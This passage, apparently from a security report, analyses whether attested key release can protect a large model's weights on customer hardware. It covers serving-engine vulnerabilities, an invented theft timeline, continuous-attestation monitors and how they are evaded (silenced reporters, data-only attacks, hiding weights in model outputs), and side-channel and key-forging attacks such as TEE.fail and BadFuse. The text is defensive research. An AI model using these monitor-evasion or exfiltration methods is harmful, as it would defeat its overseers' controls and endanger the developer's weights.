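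### How far reproducible builds have got

A build is reproducible only if every step in it is reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list up to three steps: compiling the program, assembling the container image, and packaging it for the attested environment. In a guide to building enclaves, AWS recommends pinning the base image and all dependencies to exact versions and removing sources of variation such as timestamps and file order.

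This is still hard to do for real systems. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) presents Meta's work on the Linux kernel as a proof of concept, and the kernel is only one part of an image. On cloud servers, the provider usually controls the guest's firmware as well. According to *verification spectrum*, an undated guide, most providers don't publish reproducible builds of that firmware. AWS comes closest, with open-source firmware that others can rebuild, but it still modifies the guest's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch. In the running example, the customer runs its own servers, so the developer can avoid this problem by supplying its own guest firmware.

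*Attestable builds* (2025) describes an alternative for software that is hard to rebuild exactly, in which an attested environment compiles the program. The environment downloads the source and commits to its hash, then runs the build in a sandbox. The hardware signs a statement linking this hash to the finished program, and a public log records the statement. The prototype added 42 seconds of start-up time and 14 percent to build time, and it compiled large projects without changes to their build scripts. The owner has to trust the chip maker for the build as well as for inference, although combining the method with reproducible builds can avoid relying on a single vendor.

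If neither method works, a reviewer can compile the source and use binary analysis to compare the result with the published version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention BinDiff, a tool that compares compiled programs. The reviewer then has to judge the differences, which gives weaker assurance than an exact match and takes much more work on a large program.

### The size of a serving image

None of these remedies settles whether anyone can audit the whole image. A typical serving image contains a Linux kernel, a GPU driver, Python, PyTorch (a machine-learning library), a serving framework and the libraries these depend on. The kernel's source alone has tens of millions of lines, though most are drivers and options that a guest never uses. NVIDIA distributes much of its GPU computing software only in compiled form, so an outside auditor can't read that source.

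Suppose 5 million lines of the image's source can affect what happens to the weights, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. One full reading would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work for one person. The line count and reading speed are assumptions, and a team could share the work, but each security update would bring new code to review.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic have a partial answer. The enclave program only loads and runs a model, so a well-designed one can serve many models and may rarely need changes. A developer could audit it line by line and rely on that audit for several releases. The paper also recommends starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs. But even if the program stays the same, the kernel and PyTorch will keep changing because they need regular security patches, and the paper warns that a flaw in either endangers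 the whole enclave.

BadAML suggests that reading more lines would not be enough either. The interface was an industry standard that gave AML access to memory by design. The Linux sandbox took only 396 lines of C. Engineers knew what the code did, but confidential computing had changed which inputs they could trust. An audit therefore has to check every assumption about the host as well as the code. For the 1 TB example, a list of everything the guest accepts from the customer's server would be a better starting point than the 5 million lines.

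A hardware design that gives the key only to the GPU, like the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, could shrink the problem much further. The Linux kernel, Python and the rest of the serving software on the main processor could then run outside any attested environment. The developer would still have to audit the code that runs on the GPU.

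## Software taken over after the key is released

The second premise is that nobody takes over the guest's software while it runs. The broker can't check this, because it decides before the guest answers any requests. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, where a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it.

In the 1 TB example, the gap covers almost all of the guest's running time. If the launch, the check and the key release take 30 minutes and the guest then runs for 30 days, the check falls in the first 0.07 percent of that time. For the rest, the guest holds the plaintext weights and processes whatever its users send.

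The customer, not the developer, chooses the model's users, and the customer may itself be the attacker. It has valid credentials for the model and controls the network around the guest.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that parses inputs could let an attacker run arbitrary code in the enclave. Besides prompts, the guest parses the replies its clients receive from the key broker, over encrypted connections and from DNS lookups. These replies arrive through the host, so an attacker on the host can pose as the server and send a malformed reply.

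Memory encryption doesn't protect the weights from compromised software inside the guest, because that software reads memory in decrypted form. An attacker who controls the inference server also controls its open GPU session, and can copy the weights back from the GPU with the same driver calls the server uses, without administrator rights.

### A video link that runs code

Attackers have had real bugs to work with. vLLM is an open-source engine for serving language models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an advisory dated February 2, describes how a link to a malicious video let an outsider run commands on a vLLM server. The attack combined two faults:

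1. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned the image library's error message to the sender. The message contained an address in the heap, the memory a program allocates while it runs.
2. The decoder for JPEG 2000 images in OpenCV/FFmpeg, which vLLM used for video, could write past the end of its buffer in the heap. An attacker could use this to overwrite neighboring data and take control of the program.

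The overflow alone would have been hard to exploit because operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, estimates that the leaked address cut the attacker's search from 4 billion guesses to about 8.

The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected only servers with a video model, on versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1. A default installation required no login. Even on a server that required an API key, one route processed the malicious request before checking the key. Orca Security wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack in the wild, though a detailed technical description was already available.

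The buffer overflow was outside vLLM's own code, so a developer could have read every line of vLLM and still approved an image containing it.

### SGLang and Triton

SGLang is another open-source serving engine. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published at least four notes about it in 2026, each on a flaw that lets an attacker run code.

Several of these flaws involve pickle, a Python format for storing objects that can run hidden code when loaded. SGLang's module for generating images and other media accepted pickles from the network without requiring a login. *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives this flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as vulnerable. An attack requires that the module be switched on and that the attacker can reach one network port.

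CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on May 18 and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) on July 16. When each note appeared, no patch was available and the maintainers had not responded. The flaws in each note depended on an optional feature. A developer who followed the notes could switch the feature off or block its port inside the image, but had no fixed version to approve.

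Another SGLang flaw doesn't require the attacker to run any code. When the operator had set no API keys, SGLang exposed two endpoints (addresses that accept commands) that used NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. According to CERT/CC, a remote attacker could take the whole model by using these endpoints to make the server broadcast its weights and then transfer them.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server had a comparable problem in 2025. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an attack that starts with an oversized request. Triton's error message revealed the name of a private memory region that two of its internal processes used to communicate. Triton also lets clients name a shared memory region for their inputs and outputs, and it didn't check who owned the region. An attacker could therefore submit the private name, then read and change the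 processes' data through ordinary requests. Wiz withheld the last steps to full control but named model theft as a possible outcome.

Wiz reported the chain of three flaws on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on August 4, 81 days later. SecurityWeek reports that two of the flaws were rated high and one medium. A developer who patched immediately only for critical flaws would have put off fixing all three, although together they could let an outsider take over the server.

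These advisories describe ordinary servers, and none reports a theft of weights from an attested guest. But a guest that runs the same version has the same bug, and its measurement still matches the expected value.

### From boot to theft

Suppose the developer's model accepts video and its approved image contains a vLLM version older than 0.14.1. The dates of the flaw are real, but the rest of the timeline is invented.

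| Time (2026) | Event | What reaches the broker |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 09:00 | The customer launches the guest, and the hardware measures the image | Nothing yet |
| 09:02 | The guest requests the key | Valid evidence with an accepted measurement, so the broker releases the key |
| 09:30 | The weights are in GPU memory, and the first prompts arrive | Nothing |
| February 2 | The flaw becomes public, together with the fixed version | Nothing |
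| February 3, 10:00 | The developer approves a patched image and deletes the old measurement | The new policy, but no message from the guest |
| 22:00 | An attacker sends a prompt with a malicious video link and takes over the inference server | Nothing |
| 22:05 | The attacker starts copying the weights to an outside server | Nothing |
| February 4, 09:00 | The customer restarts on the patched image | Valid evidence with the new measurement, so the broker releases the key again |

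The broker's log shows two valid releases. The developer patched the flaw within a day and retired the old image, but these changes only take effect at the next start. An attacker who had found the flaw before February 2 could have exploited it on any of the previous 21 days.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an inference service needs to decrypt the weights, which makes it harder to request the key at other times. This would not affect the attack in the timeline, because the attacker never requests the key.

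Frequent restarts would help a little. If the customer had restarted the guest at 20:00 on February 3, the broker would have refused the old image. A restart also clears code that exists only in the guest's memory. But each restart requires loading a terabyte again, and the customer decides when to restart. If the image still has the flaw, the attacker can send the same link again afterward.

### Checking more than once

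The main proposal for closing the gap is to keep checking the software after the key is released. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. It is a public review draft from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

Their design collects evidence in three layers.

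| Layer | Evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Signed hardware report, firmware versions, debug status, and a report from each GPU where the policy requires it | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of containers, programs and libraries, and a signed inventory of components | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | State of the kernel, new processes, outgoing connections, and patterns of system calls | Pass, alert or fail |

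The platform and image layers largely extend the broker's start-up checks. The runtime layer is new, with a suggested interval of 60 seconds between checks. One half of it monitors the kernel. For example, rootkits often change the table of system calls, the functions through which programs ask the kernel for services, so the runtime layer hashes this table and compares the result with the value from boot.

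The other half monitors applications. Small programs in the kernel record every new process and every attempted outgoing connection, and the system compares them with a list of expected behavior. Operators can start in a learning mode, in which a deviation raises an alert but doesn't withdraw trust.

A failure in any active layer fails the whole machine. If the policy requires GPU attestation, one bad GPU out of eight is enough.

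Software in the guest, or at a higher privilege level on the same machine, compares the evidence with the expected values and sends out only a signed verdict. Spina and colleagues give two practical reasons for not exporting the evidence itself. A kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send out every minute, and the raw evidence would reveal details of the workload. In the running example, the developer would receive the verdicts in a service run alongside its broker.

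### Silence and false reports

An attacker who takes over the guest will want to block evidence of the takeover, so Spina and colleagues treat missing reports as a failure. If a machine sends no evidence for twice the reporting interval, 120 seconds by default, the reporting service publishes a fail. If the reporting service itself stops reporting, the receiver stops trusting the machine.

An attacker can't replay an old passing verdict, because each message includes a timestamp, a signature and a counter that only goes up. The receiver rejects any counter value that isn't higher than the last. Verdicts also go into a public log that nobody can edit, so if a reporting service changes a verdict, the mismatch is visible.

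These rules protect the verdict as it is sent out, but the appraiser, the software that reaches the verdict, also has to be trustworthy. The design allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the inference server, within the same guest. An attacker who gains control of the guest's kernel could then tamper with it, and Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority". Their other option, for AMD processors, is safer because the appraiser runs at a privilege level above the guest's kernel, where an attacker in the kernel can't change it.

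The heartbeat can make an honest customer's machine fail, because a three-minute network outage looks the same as an attacker cutting the connection. The framework recommends redeploying a failed machine instead of repairing it, which in the example means loading another terabyte.

### Attacks the runtime checks would miss

On February 3, the platform and image layers would pass because the attacker hasn't changed the firmware or any file. The kernel checks would also pass if the attack stays inside the inference server.

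Whether the application checks detect an attack depends on how careful the attacker is. A new shell would show up as an unexpected process, and a connection to an unknown server would show up as unexpected traffic, which the monitoring programs could also block. An attacker who works only within the server's own process and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers would produce neither sign. The checks wouldn't detect the weights being copied back from the GPU either. Spina and colleagues note that evidence about GPU behavior, such as memory access patterns, depends on vendor telemetry, which is not yet standardized.

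Much serving software is written in Python, which makes a takeover after key release harder to detect. Linux can hash program files as it loads them, but it may miss scripts that a Python program fetches or generates while running.

The framework's threat annex, MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026), lists what remains:

- **Memory-safety bugs.** A buffer overflow like the one in the vLLM attack stays in the code. The framework tries to detect and contain what the attacker does next.
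- **Data-only attacks.** An attacker can change valid data in a program's memory without running new code, for example by setting a flag that marks a user as an administrator. On a model server, the same trick could switch on a disabled endpoint that exports weights.
- **A silenced reporter.** Nobody can force a compromised reporting service to announce a breach, so the receiver has to infer it from the missing heartbeat.
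- **Permitted channels.** The monitor checks where traffic goes but normally not what it contains, so an attacker can hide data in an allowed connection.
- **Credentials already issued.** A stolen credential works until it expires or someone revokes it. The main framework suggests a lifetime of at most two to three reporting intervals, which is two to three minutes at the default.

The main framework's kernel checks can miss code attached to kernel functions through Linux's built-in debugging and performance tools. A sufficiently privileged attacker can use these tools to redirect the kernel without changing the system call table. Implementations have to search for such hooks separately or disclose that they don't.

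The detection claims are best read as design goals for now, because nobody has yet shown how well any of this works in practice. MITRE says its threat list is neither exhaustive nor formally tested, and it leaves testing the mitigations against a reference implementation to future work. The working group also includes Invary, which has a stake in the result because it makes the kernel monitor that the annex gives as an example.

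### What revoking trust can do

Even if the monitoring catches the attacker, revoking keys doesn't stop an inference server, which, like server B, no longer needs the broker once it has loaded the weights. Spina and colleagues recommend that the key service release keys only after a pass and revoke them after a fail, so that the workload "effectively becomes inert". That makes sense for a workload that keeps requesting keys, such as a database that needs a new one for every file it opens.

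Revocation still has some effect. The guest gets no more keys, its short-lived credentials expire, and the developer's other services can reject its connections. A receiver that controls the network can also block the guest's traffic. In the running example the customer controls the network, so the developer can only ask the customer to block that traffic.

Over a 10 gigabit-per-second link, an attacker needs about 13 minutes to send 1 TB of weights. Up to 75 GB, or 7.5 percent, can leave in the 60 seconds between two checks, and up to 150 GB in the 120 seconds before a machine that stops responding is treated as failed. Cutting the connection promptly could therefore keep most of the weights from being stolen, and a cap on outgoing traffic would give the developer more time. If the developer only revokes the key, the attacker can still copy all the weights.

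A stronger design would have software at the higher privilege level, out of the attacker's reach, stop the guest and clear its memory and the GPU's as soon as a check fails, without waiting for the customer. Spina and colleagues list other responses, such as withdrawing key access, blocking traffic and raising alerts, and leave the choice to the organization that receives the verdicts. Erasure would remove the weights from that server, but the attacker would keep any part already sent out.

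## Attacks on the hardware that holds the weights

The third premise is that nobody outside the guest can read its memory or the GPU's, and the fourth is that the attestation evidence is genuine. Researchers have broken both, in some cases with equipment that costs less than a server and access that the customer in the 1 TB example already has.

The attacks have two possible outcomes. In a reading attack, the broker correctly accepts a genuine environment, but someone outside extracts secrets from it. In a forging attack, the broker accepts false evidence and sends the data key to an unprotected machine.

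An attacker who reads the weights directly has to recover most of 10^12 numbers, while forging attestation evidence takes only a signing key of a few dozen bytes. The broker then releases the data key, which decrypts the weights already on the customer's disks. An attacker can also read a key instead of the weights, in which case the size of the model doesn't slow the attack.

### Why encrypted memory leaks patterns

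Several of these attacks exploit the same weakness. The memory encryption on current servers is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the guest keeps its memory key. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the scheme as:

m = T(a), c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here v is the value written, a is its address, T turns the address into a mask m, P is the cipher with the guest's key, c is the ciphertext and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who sees the ciphertext repeat across two writes to an address therefore knows that the guest wrote the same value twice, even though they can't decrypt it. When a program's writes depend on a secret, the pattern of repeats can reveal the secret.

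A chip can prevent this by counting the writes to each block and mixing the count into the encryption, but the counters take up memory and time. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of counters. Intel's SGX on PCs varied the encryption with every write, but the server version does not. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back, which Intel took to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

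Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, notes that Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX, partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

An attacker can read the ciphertext with software on the host or record it with a device on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide the ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the bus.

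### Recovering weights from ciphertext patterns

Before HyperTheft, researchers had used these patterns to steal cryptographic keys but generally thought neural networks were safe. A network performs the same sequence of matrix operations whatever its weights are, so its timing and memory accesses reveal little. But the operations repeatedly write intermediate results to the same addresses, and those results depend on the weights.

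Yuan and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the host and records whether consecutive writes to each memory address produced the same ciphertext. They trained a second network to turn this record into weights for a substitute model that performs the same task. They chose this over recovering the exact weights because a few wrong values can make a network useless. The attacker needs to know only the type of input and the type of task, and never has to query the victim's model. Training took seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU.

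The team generated more than 8,000 sets of substitute weights from 17 victim networks, and the substitutes were 77 to 97 percent accurate on the classification tasks. In a test with ten classes of photographs, a single simple substitute for a ResNet (a common image network) was 68 to 73 percent accurate. A majority vote of 21 substitutes reached 91 to 94 percent, close to the original's 90 to 95 percent.

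The attacked models were all image classifiers, except for one network that predicts stock prices. The largest was a vision transformer, and the researchers placed only its attention layers in the protected environment. They simulated the leak for the smaller networks because the tool for recording it didn't support AMD's latest firmware. On programs that both could run, the simulation and the recording tool gave identical records.

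The attack would be much harder to use on the 1 TB model. A substitute that sorts photographs into ten classes is a small network that a thief could train without stealing anything. A substitute for a large language model would have to do almost everything the original does, and nobody has shown that a second network can generate the weights for such a substitute. The GPU also does the matrix operations in this example, so most of the intermediate results that HyperTheft relies on never reach the guest's encrypted memory.

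Later work has extended the method. *Cipher Steal* (2025), by the same group, recovers a network's inputs instead of its weights, which threatens the customer's prompts. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers all the first-layer weights of models in SGX enclaves, with an average error below 1 percent. It exploits activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) whose memory accesses depend on their inputs. Such functions are common in popular machine-learning libraries. *DNN Latency Sequencing* also targets SGX but extracts only the architecture. None of the three attacks recovered all the weights of a language model.

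### Electromagnetic leakage from GPUs

A chip emits electromagnetic radiation as it works, and the strength of the signal depends partly on the data it is processing. Confidential mode doesn't prevent this, because the GPU's cores have to compute on plaintext in any mode.

To find a weight, an attacker needs to know the inputs that the GPU multiplies by it. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the chip's power consumption would vary across those inputs and compares the prediction with the measurements. The value whose prediction correlates best with the measurements is probably the right one. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at two distances.

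Researchers put a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board that leaves the silicon exposed, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This took 100,000 to 300,000 measurements on average, compared with millions in earlier work. The researchers could choose the network's inputs and set most of them to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight.

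The long-range test used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on an RTX 4090 consumer graphics card. The antenna was a meter away, behind glass. After 2 million measurements, the researchers looked for one weight in each of three matrices. The hardware combines eight weights in each result, and the researchers assumed they already knew the other seven, which left 5,106 candidates for each target. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for the second and twelfth for the third.

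Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the long-range leak is not yet practical. Without the known neighbors, the attacker must also guess the combined contribution of the other seven weights, which can take up to 32 bits. They estimate at most 44 bits per weight, or about 18 trillion guesses. The weights in the 1 TB example are one byte each, so the same reasoning gives at most 8 + 32 = 40 bits, or about 10^12 guesses per weight and 10^24 for the whole model. A computer that tested 10^15 guesses a second would need about 35 years, and it would have to compare each guess with thousands of measurements.

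The attacker also has less control over a language model's inputs. A user can choose the words in a prompt, but the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers, so the user can't set most of those numbers to zero, as the attacker could in the Jetson test.

The attack comes closer to being practical when the attacker needs only a small share of the weights. Some developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief who already has the public model needs to steal only the additional weights. The developer in the 1 TB example trained the whole model, so the thief would need all of it.

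Metal shielding around the server would stop the long-range version, but not a customer who can open the server. Kraken recommends mixing random values into the calculation or varying its order to protect against a close probe. The paper includes no response from NVIDIA, whose threat model excludes side channels.

### Reading GPU memory and the CloakLM defense

An attacker who could read the GPU's memory would not have to infer the weights from emissions, because the weights are stored there in plaintext on Hopper and probably on Blackwell. Jain and colleagues argue that someone with physical access could recover them by probing the hardware, even in confidential mode, but they don't demonstrate it. The wiring to this memory is inside the GPU package, so it is harder to reach than an ordinary server's memory modules, which sit in slots accessible to anyone who opens the case.

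TunnelS and Hermes are attacks on GPUs without confidential computing. TunnelS uses a modified driver on another machine to copy GPU memory over the PCIe connection while it is idle. Hermes uses a hardware device to record the traffic on that connection. Confidential mode is designed to stop both.

Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and stores them in large continuous blocks, which helps an attacker rebuild the model from a copy of GPU memory. In the TunnelS test, the researchers copied the memory of an unprotected GPU and rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 layers, in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check the result. The test produced the largest recovery of language-model weights among the attacks covered here.

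Their defense, CloakLM, makes such a copy harder to interpret. It loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights over GPU memory in 2 MB pages, and fills the PCIe connection with dummy traffic. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges stored in continuous physical memory fell from 91 percent to 2.4 percent. The researchers could no longer rebuild even 64 MB within the same eight hours. That amount takes up 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways.

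| Part of CloakLM | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Loading layers in random order | Negligible |
| Scattering the pages | About 1.5 seconds per GPU each time |
| Dummy PCIe traffic during loading | About 1.1 seconds per GB |
| Generating text afterward | No measurable slowdown |

The researchers measured these overheads on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. If the extra loading time grows in proportion to model size, each start of the 1 TB model would take about 18 minutes longer. Scattering the pages again while the model runs adds little overhead if it happens at most once every 1,000 steps. The dummy traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

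CloakLM's protection depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers being trustworthy, but the customer controls them in the running example. The developer could instead include CloakLM in the approved guest image, where it would add a second layer of protection if someone managed to read the GPU's memory chips.

CloakLM would add little protection because it leaves the contents of each page unencrypted. The attacker in the test tried different page orders until the model gave the right output. A better attacker might compare the values in the pages to work out which ones belong together. GPUs also usually keep the table that maps pages to addresses in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory might include the correct order. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CloakLM fails against anyone who can read that table. They don't claim to make theft impossible, but aim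 to make it more expensive than training an equivalent model.

Their test of Hermes is weaker evidence because they emulated the hardware device in software and the target model was a small image classifier. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

### TEE.fail and forged Intel evidence

TEE.fail, disclosed in 2025, is a physical attack on the server's main memory. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic. It cost them less than $1,000, using secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, and in the 1 TB example the customer has both the server and the administrator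 rights.

The earlier interposer attacks WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers tested it on Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors.

On Intel machines, researchers extracted the key that vouches for a server's attestation evidence. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key, which an Intel-signed enclave holds on each server. The enclave's calculations with the key produce ciphertext patterns that reveal it, and the researchers needed to observe only one signing operation. Intel's status for the machine was "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it.

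With this key, the researchers could sign evidence for a TDX guest that didn't exist, on any computer. The broker's release condition gives no protection against this:

- The signature is valid, since it leads back to Intel's certificates.
- The forger can write any accepted firmware version and measurement into the evidence.
- The forger signs after receiving the nonce, so the evidence is fresh.
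- The temporary public key in the evidence belongs to the forger.

The researchers could also pass the GPU check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested a notebook host for programmers and a front end for a language model, both built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX guests. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

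In these tests, the GPU's report was genuine but described a GPU somewhere else. Normally the guest's measured software links the report to the guest by checking the GPU it is about to use. If the guest's evidence is false, the verifier cannot tell what software is running or whether it checked the GPU. A forger can also run the model in another country, so key release cannot restrict where the model runs.

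A design that releases the data key directly to the GPU should resist this kind of forgery better. The broker would encrypt the key so that only an approved GPU could decrypt it, which means a false report about the processor would not help the attacker. TEE.fail did not extract any keys from a GPU.

### Stealing a key from a genuine guest

On AMD servers, TEE.fail read signing keys from a program inside a confidential guest, but it does not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The guest ran on Zen 5, which supports hiding ciphertext from the host. The program used a version of OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library, whose timing is designed not to depend on the key. The keys still leaked through ciphertext patterns on the memory bus.

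The researchers carried out a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs contracts in SGX enclaves. All its validators, the computers that process transactions, share one master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without having to forge evidence or touch the server's attestation key.

Key release for model weights has the same weak point. An attacker who extracted the temporary private key from a genuine guest could decrypt the broker's reply and use the data key inside to decrypt the files on disk. Nobody has published this attack against a model's key broker, and its difficulty would depend on how the guest's software handles the key. Still, the attacker would need to extract only a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights, and the attestation evidence would be entirely accurate.

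Battering RAM exploits the same deterministic encryption differently, using an interposer that makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. It can switch on the duplicate address after start-up, so AMD's start-up check for this type of attack does not detect it.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, both companies said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, as they had said about the two earlier attacks.

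### BadFuse and forged AMD evidence

BadFuse achieves a similar result without physical access on Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin (2026) used it in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* to extract the root secret from which a chip derives its attestation signing keys.

AMD designed those keys so that a chip running old firmware can't pretend to run new firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret s_255 and applies a one-way hash function H repeatedly:

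s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

Firmware of version 10 receives s_10 and can calculate s_9, s_8 and so on, but it can't reverse the hash to get s_11. An attacker who takes over version 10 can therefore sign as version 10 or older, and a broker that requires version 11 rejects the attacker's evidence. The scheme fails if the attacker gets s_255, since every version's secret can be calculated from it, including those of versions AMD hasn't released yet.

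Shen and Qin combined two flaws to get the root secret. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the chip's security processor. The second is a missing access restriction on the fuses, the one-time switches in the silicon that store the secret. With the secret, they could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to change the firmware stored on the motherboard. Server operators can normally do this remotely, so nobody has to open the machine. Shen and Qin tested the attack on the EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, and don't claim a result for newer generations. A 2021 attack they cite obtained such secrets by disturbing the chip's power supply, but it required physical access.

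Researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let software break AMD's isolation, including RMPocalypse, CacheWarp and StackWarp. A broker normally keeps out unpatched machines by requiring a minimum firmware version, but BadFuse defeats this check on Milan servers. The customer could keep the vulnerable firmware, use a known flaw to read the guest's memory, and send the broker a report that claims the latest version. A forger can also produce a report without running a guest, as with TEE.fail.

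### AMD's response to BadFuse

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until February 24 and later until May 12, because it also affects some workstation processors. AMD then issued a security brief. They reported BadFuse on April 8. AMD answered on April 29 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

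BadFuse depends on an earlier flaw, as AMD says, but that doesn't make the attack less serious. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021, but it lies in code permanently built into the chip. New firmware can't remove it, and a host operator can reinstall the old firmware. AMD relied on the attestation report to reveal the old version, but BadFuse lets the attacker falsify the version field.

The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover BadFuse either, because the attack requires only malicious host software and firmware, which SEV-SNP's threat model already includes.

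The developer can deal with BadFuse by refusing to release keys to Milan processors, whatever firmware they report. This is a minor restriction if the customer is buying new servers. The refusal also has to cover evidence signed with the alternative keys that some cloud providers use, because AMD delivers those keys to each chip protected by the same root secret.

### Which results apply to large language models

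The published results differ greatly in what they recovered and on what kind of model.

| Researchers | What they recovered | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Substitute weights for the same task | None; image and stock-price networks |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | All 288 weights of one layer | None; a small image network |
| Horvath and colleagues, long range | One weight, with two others narrowed down | Llama 3.2 1B, with seven neighboring weights assumed known |
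| Jain and colleagues | Up to 11 GB of weights | A Llama model on an unprotected GPU |
| Chuang and colleagues | Intel attestation keys, and private keys from guests | No weights, though a language-model front end passed attestation unprotected |
| Shen and Qin | The root secret of a Milan processor | None needed, since the broker would release the key for any model |

No attack in the table has read a large model's weights out of a GPU in confidential mode, which supports the third premise for the weights themselves, at least for now. The attacks on keys are more dangerous to the 1 TB model, even though none of them recovered any weights, because they work equally well for a model of any size and have succeeded on server hardware of the kind a customer would use.

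### Physical attacks on the customer's premises

Vendors have good reasons to leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Server processors are meant for data centers, where the operator controls who can enter. Better memory encryption would use more memory and slow the machine down. Jain and colleagues note that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data at some level, so a vendor that promised full protection would probably break the promise.

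The exclusion of physical attacks matters little to a developer if a large cloud provider runs the servers. The provider has locked buildings and staff procedures, and it would lose far more business than one model is worth if customers caught it tapping memory modules. Key gating protects the weights against the provider's ordinary administrators and other tenants, which is much of what the developer wants.

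In the 1 TB example, the customer owns the building, so it has the access that the vendors exclude. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks, where anyone can join from any location with a server that passes attestation. A developer is in a somewhat better position because it knows its customer and can write penalties into a contract.

A contract will deter many companies, but it gives less protection against a customer's dishonest employee or a government that orders the customer to cooperate. The equipment is no real obstacle, because the interposer costs less than $1,000, while Horvath and colleagues put the cost of training a large network at up to tens of millions of dollars. The attacker also needs skill and time, since Chuang and colleagues had to work out how the processor distributes data over its memory modules before their attack worked. Later attackers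 can build on what they published.

Limiting the release policy to specific chips doesn't solve this, because the list has to include the customer's own chips, which the customer can attack.

The developer can also require someone other than the customer to house the servers, or supply them in sealed, tamper-evident cases. Either measure would move the deployment closer to RAND's first condition, which requires protection against physical attack. Both reduce the benefit of running the model on the customer's own premises, and a seal may not reveal tampering until the weights have been stolen.

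If the customer keeps full physical control of the hardware, the developer should assume that a determined customer can get the weights. Whether to ship them then depends on how much the developer would lose if that customer had the model. For its most capable models, the safer choice is not to ship the weights.

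## Insiders with authorized access

The fifth premise, which the broker can't test, is that the people who control the image, the release policy and the keys do not misuse them.

Dishonest staff can misuse authorized access, and so can an outsider who takes over an administrator's account. RAND notes that measures against insiders therefore also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

Recruiting an insider may be easier than most people assume. According to RAND, recruiters can hide who they work for and tailor their story to the target's beliefs, such as by posing as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. They can also persuade an employee to copy one file as a small favor, then threaten to report the employee unless they continue. Some states train people before a company hires them. RAND adds that much insider risk comes from unintentional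 mistakes by employees.

### What each insider can do

In the 1 TB example, the people with access work for either the customer or the developer, and their powers differ widely.

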